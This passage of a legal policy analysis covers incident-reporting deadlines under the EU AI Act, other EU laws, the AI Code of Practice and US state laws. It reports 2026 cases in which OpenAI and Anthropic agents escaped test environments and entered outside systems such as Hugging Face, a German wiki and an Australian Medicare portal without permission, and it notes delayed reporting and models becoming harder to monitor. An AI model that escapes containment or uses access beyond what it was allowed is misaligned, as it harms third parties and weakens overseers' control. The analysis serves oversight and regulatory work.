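AFME went further and called DORA, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Cyber Resilience Act "always" equivalent. It wanted the exemption to include rights infringements that the GDPR covers. Guidance cannot extend the exemption to these infringements, because Article 73(9) expressly still requires providers to report them. The overlap is also smaller than AFME suggests. The GDPR's reporting duty concerns security breaches that expose, alter or destroy personal data, so it does not cover a credit model that discriminates while working as designed.

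Neither exemption applies to other products in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and toys. The Commission accepts that providers may have to report the same incident under two laws and has promised to explain later how the laws relate.

### The other EU deadlines

Each of the five laws in the questionnaire has its own trigger and deadlines. The table shows those in force in December 2026. DORA's deadlines come from a 2025 delegated regulation, and the reporting duty in the Cyber Resilience Act has applied only since September 2026.

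| Law | Who reports what | First notice | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Essential and important entities: significant incidents | 24 hours | Fuller notification within 72 hours of awareness; final report a month after that notification |
| CER | Critical entities: significant disruption of essential services, actual or potential | 24 hours, unless operationally unable | Detailed report within a month, where relevant |
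| DORA | Financial entities: major computer incidents | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, normally at most 24 hours after awareness | Intermediate report within 72 hours of the first notice; final report a month after the intermediate one |
| GDPR | Data controllers: personal data breaches, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours | Missing information in stages, without undue further delay |
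| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of digital products: exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents | 24 hours | Fuller notification within 72 hours of awareness; final report 14 days after a fix is available (vulnerabilities) or a month after the notification (incidents) |

Suppose hackers tamper with the software that balances an electricity grid, causing it to destroy transformers that take a year to replace. The grid operator and the software supplier both learn of this on a Monday morning. By Tuesday morning, the operator must send an early warning under NIS2, and the supplier must send one under the Cyber Resilience Act. The supplier's Article 73 report is due by the end of Wednesday, unless the Commission's exemption applies. Fuller notifications under both cybersecurity laws are due by Thursday morning, along with a GDPR notice if the hackers also took customer data.

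The employers' federation BusinessEurope complained about such overlaps before the draft appeared. Its *Simplification of the Digital Rulebook* (2025) describes how one cyber incident can require reports under NIS2, the GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act. Article 73 adds another recipient, though its report should also explain what the AI system did, which the others may not. Repeating the facts common to these reports is avoidable. The template has a field for reports already made under other laws, and AFME asked for reference numbers as well, so that authorities could match the reports.

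### A single portal for incident reports

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports as part of the Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the AI amendments that became law in July 2026. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises the principle as "report once, share many". A company would file through one portal run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which would pass the information to the authorities each law specifies.

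The proposal does not cover Article 73. Taylor Wessing lists the affected laws as NIS2, the GDPR, DORA, CER, the Cyber Resilience Act and eIDAS, the EU's law on electronic identification. Conventus Law mentions plans to add electricity and aviation rules, but not the AI Act. AFME had asked for any such hub to include Article 73 reports. The technology association DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the wider proposal, and the association's *Digital omnibus* (2026) lists the growing number of reporting portals among the industry's long-standing complaints.

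A portal would save less work than the slogan suggests, because even if the legislators added Article 73 to it, a provider would still have to decide separately whether each law required a report and by when. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* notes that the triggers, required content and deadlines under NIS2 would not change. The Commission did, however, propose to extend the GDPR deadline from 72 to 96 hours and require notification only for high-risk breaches.

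Member states agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and the next step was negotiations with Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). According to a presentation published by the Council of the EU, ENISA would have 18 months from the law's entry into force to build the portal, with a pilot for each law added. The law would have had to enter into force by June 2026 to guarantee a portal by 2 December 2027, so the first Article 73 reports will almost certainly go straight to the national authorities or the AI Office.

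## Incident reporting for general-purpose models under Article 55

Providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, already have to report serious incidents. Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, and the amendments of July 2026 did not postpone it. It covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

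*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, quotes Article 55(1)(c), which requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act sets no deadline in days. If a provider reports after three weeks, the Commission has to show that the delay was undue, for instance because the company had enough facts for a useful report after three days.

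### The deadlines in the Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. Its safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets four deadlines for the initial report.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
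| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

Three of the four limits match those in Article 73, and the five-day limit is new. The Code has no shorter limit for widespread infringements, so discrimination by a model in ten countries falls under the 15-day limit.

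The reporting period also starts later than under Article 73. It runs from the day the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonably likely causal link counts as involvement. Suppose a power grid fails on a Monday, and on Thursday a model provider finds that an agent running on its model probably sent the faulty commands. The Code's two-day limit ends on Saturday, even if the provider read about the blackout on Monday. The EU's general rules on counting time probably do not extend the deadline to the next working day, because the Code is not an act of the Council or the Commission.

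The initial report must cover the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the provider's response and any recommendations to the authorities. The provider can give the root cause later and may state that it does not yet know a detail. It must update the report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and submit a final report within 60 days after that. Under the Code, which is stricter than Article 73 on this point, an incident counts as resolved once the provider has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to address the related systemic risks.

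The Code's deadlines are also weaker because all four apply "save in exceptional circumstances", which the Code does not define. Companies that have not signed the Code have no fixed deadline. If a signatory misses one, it has broken a voluntary commitment, but the Commission would still have to prove undue delay under the Act. Samwald and colleagues state that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so a provider that has all the facts on day one and reports a cyberattack on day five may meet the Code's deadline and still have delayed unduly.

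The Commission published a template for Article 55 reports on 4 November 2025, separate from its draft template for high-risk systems. According to act legal, the Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which is also stated in the Code's recitals. A company that provides both a general-purpose model and a high-risk hiring tool that runs on it may have to report the same incident to the AI Office on two forms.

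### Fines under Article 101

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (黃, 2026, *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*). For a company the size of OpenAI, the 3% figure is higher and sets the maximum. The Commission can therefore fine a provider directly for a late report under Article 55, whereas the penalty for a late report under Article 73 depends on national law.

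The Commission has been able to fine providers only since 2 August 2026, a year after the reporting duty began to apply. It would have difficulty fining a provider for a delay that ended in June 2026. But the duty to report does not lapse when a provider ignores it. If an incident in May was reportable and the provider had still not reported it in September, the breach arguably continued into the period in which fines are possible.

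### The incidents of 2026

Four cases became public between July and September 2026, all involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little or no supervision. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) report in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that in July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In May, thousands of OpenAI agents posted about 18,000 messages on a German wiki that they were only permitted to read, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Independent researchers say that OpenAI agents also targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI replied that the agents did harmless tasks and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit security flaws (Euractiv, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident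 de sécurité*). Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests.

The exact July dates in the table come from a machine-written news item, 金融界's *欧盟委员会称已收到OpenAI和Anthropic答复，正评估两家公司就AI模型侵入其他机构系统事件提供的信息* (2026). A dash marks a date missing from these press accounts.

| Case | Event | Discovery by the company | Report to the AI Office | Became public |
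|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July | — | Yes, date — | 21 July |
| OpenAI and the German wiki | May | — | Accounts conflict | 4 September |
| OpenAI and RubyGems | May | — | No formal report by 18 September | 11 September |
| Anthropic and three organisations | — | — | — | 30 July (31 July according to 黃) |

Anthropic later found a fourth case, and 金融界 dates the earliest known incident to January.

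OpenAI knew of its models' role in the Hugging Face breach by 21 July, so the Code's five-day deadline for reporting it fell no later than 26 July. Whether the company met that deadline depends on when it discovered the breach and when it filed its report. If the same limit applied to Anthropic's cases, the deadline for those disclosed on 30 July fell no later than 4 August.

The accounts of the wiki case contradict each other. Asked about the wiki on 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) also connects the report with the wiki. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach but not the wiki. Regnier may have meant the Hugging Face report, which would explain the difference, but The Brussels Times does not quote him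 saying which incident the report covered.

The difference affects how one judges OpenAI. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, assumes that OpenAI reported the wiki case and sees the company as reporting more than the law clearly requires. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI instead reads the duty narrowly and reports only the most serious cases. The RubyGems case fits Euractiv's interpretation better, unless OpenAI is right that its agents did nothing harmful there.

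GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, AI companies, victims and government evaluators, and cites this as a sign of gaps in the reporting rules. That inference is only partly right for the EU. Reports to the AI Office are largely confidential, so the reporting duty could work well without the public hearing of an incident. The RubyGems incident is better evidence of a gap, because the AI Office had no formal report of it.

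### The AI Office's requests for information

The Commission first used its new powers in the last week of August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, did not name the developers.

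The Commission's demand for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks was public by 9 October, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to Constantin, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

A second round followed in November. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about the number of incidents suggests that the AI Office may not have had a complete set of incident reports, because it could have used one to count the reportable incidents itself. However,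 even a complete set would not have included cases that the companies considered too minor to report.

黃 reports that the companies' second replies arrived on 24 November and that Regnier declined to publish the number of incidents. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could open in December or January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes the Commission's more cautious answer that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had neither found a breach nor imposed a fine.

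If a company does not answer a request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for failing to respond. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or ask for specific measures. These powers may matter more than the fine for a late report, because the Commission can use them to obtain facts without first proving that an incident was reportable.

### Whether Article 55 covers a hack during testing

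Article 55 uses the term "serious incident", which Article 3(49) defines as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system*. Providers under Article 55 make *models*, which become systems only when someone adds other software, such as a chat interface or web browsing tools. The definition should not be read to exclude incidents involving a model alone, because that would leave Article 55(1)(c) with nothing to regulate. The agents in these cases are very likely systems anyway, because an agent that can act on other companies' computers is a model with tools.

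The list of harms is a more serious obstacle. Fischer and Presta note in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that the Hugging Face attack did not lead to death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. A hack could qualify if the agents copied personal data in breach of EU data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. But according to Fischer and Presta, most of the reported attacks exposed no personal data.

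The Commission takes a broader view, counting cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents in its non-binding July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models. The Code's five-day limit for reporting serious cyberattacks rests on the same view. A signatory that has accepted this limit would find it hard to argue that such attacks are not reportable, but it might rely on the Code's glossary, which states that the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation.

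In its draft guidance on high-risk systems, the Commission narrows the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) by requiring that infringements of fundamental rights be large in scale. For general-purpose models, it broadens the same definition by adding a kind of harm that the article does not list. The narrower reading is meant to spare authorities trivial reports, and the broader one to alert them to dangerous models. A court would want a basis in the text, and the text offers little basis for including cyberattacks unless they also cause one of the listed harms.

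Commentators disagree about the result. Fischer and Presta link to an article by Bastians and Herbosch for the view that the definition arguably does not cover the Hugging Face attack. But according to the summary at the head of that article, the attack was reportable, as the Commission also holds, though future incidents may not be.

The other dispute is whether the Act covers models still in testing. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) argues that this could exempt an unreleased model from the duties in Article 55, however dangerous it is. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing, as 黃 reports. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission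 will not enforce the Act inside a test, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official reasoned that Hugging Face has customers in the EU.

Scannell's argument is the stronger one for a model that nobody outside the company can use. A model reaches the market when its provider first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU, and an escape does not count as supplying it. The case for the exemption is much weaker if the company was testing a model it had already released, or a variant of one. The Code treats variants with weaker safeguards as versions of the same model, so a provider cannot easily avoid its commitments by removing the safeguards for a test. A court might not accept that approach under the Act.

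The Commission may have a case even if it loses the argument about reporting. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of their models, as well as from their release and use. Signatories of the Code have also agreed to assess risks before release. Stanciuc cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Such a failure would be a firmer basis for a case than a late report, though a provider could still object that the duty begins only once it has a model on the market.

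### Deadlines in US states

No federal law in the United States clearly requires companies to report such incidents. Thallam (2026) suggests in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that Congress could create a reporting regime. Three states have their own rules, which Fischer and Presta compare.

| Law | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Yes |
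| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | From the start of 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | From the start of 2027 |

California's 24-hour rule covers dangers that have not yet caused harm, which Article 55 does not. New York and Illinois will allow less time than the Code does for reporting a cyberattack. But all three laws use essentially the same narrow definition of a reportable incident, and none of the escapes so far has clearly met it. GovAI notes that California officials said the Hugging Face case fell below their threshold. Neither a 72-hour nor a 24-hour deadline would therefore have produced a report of that case in California.

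### Fixed deadlines and near misses

OpenAI's conduct in Australia is a good argument for a fixed deadline. After discovering that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, the company waited a month to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation, as Fischer and Presta recount. A company that wants to be thorough can easily persuade itself that such a delay is not "undue", but this is harder when the law sets a date and allows an incomplete first report.

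A fixed limit can also slow reporting if companies treat it as time they are entitled to use. Legislators could guard against this by amending Article 55 to follow Article 73, keeping "without undue delay" and adding the Code's limits as maximums. This would change little for signatories, who have already accepted those limits, and it would bind companies that have not signed. Five days is defensible for a cyberattack, but 72 hours would be simpler for companies that must also report in New York and Illinois, and three days is enough to find out most of what the initial report must include.

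The amendment would achieve little without a clearer list of reportable events. OpenAI and the Commission could agree on a five-day limit and still disagree about whether it applied to RubyGems. Legislators would need to add serious cybersecurity breaches to the definition for general-purpose models and state how far the reporting duty extends to testing.

Signatories of the Code do not have to report a near miss on its own. They must take near misses into account when they assess risks, and their reports on serious incidents must include any near-miss data that form a connected pattern. There is a good reason to require reports of near misses too, because a model that enters a stranger's computer and does no damage has shown the same fault as one that does damage, and other developers may have the same fault in their tests.

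A duty to report every near miss would be too broad. Developers try to provoke dangerous behaviour in tests, and Anthropic alone reviewed more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests to find its first three cases, according to 金融界. The AI Office would receive thousands of reports of tests that worked as planned. A better rule would require a report when a model gains access to or changes a system outside its provider's control without permission, whether or not harm follows. That would cover the Hugging Face, German wiki and Anthropic cases, and the RubyGems case if the researchers' account is right. It would exclude a model that tries to break out of a sealed test environment and fails.
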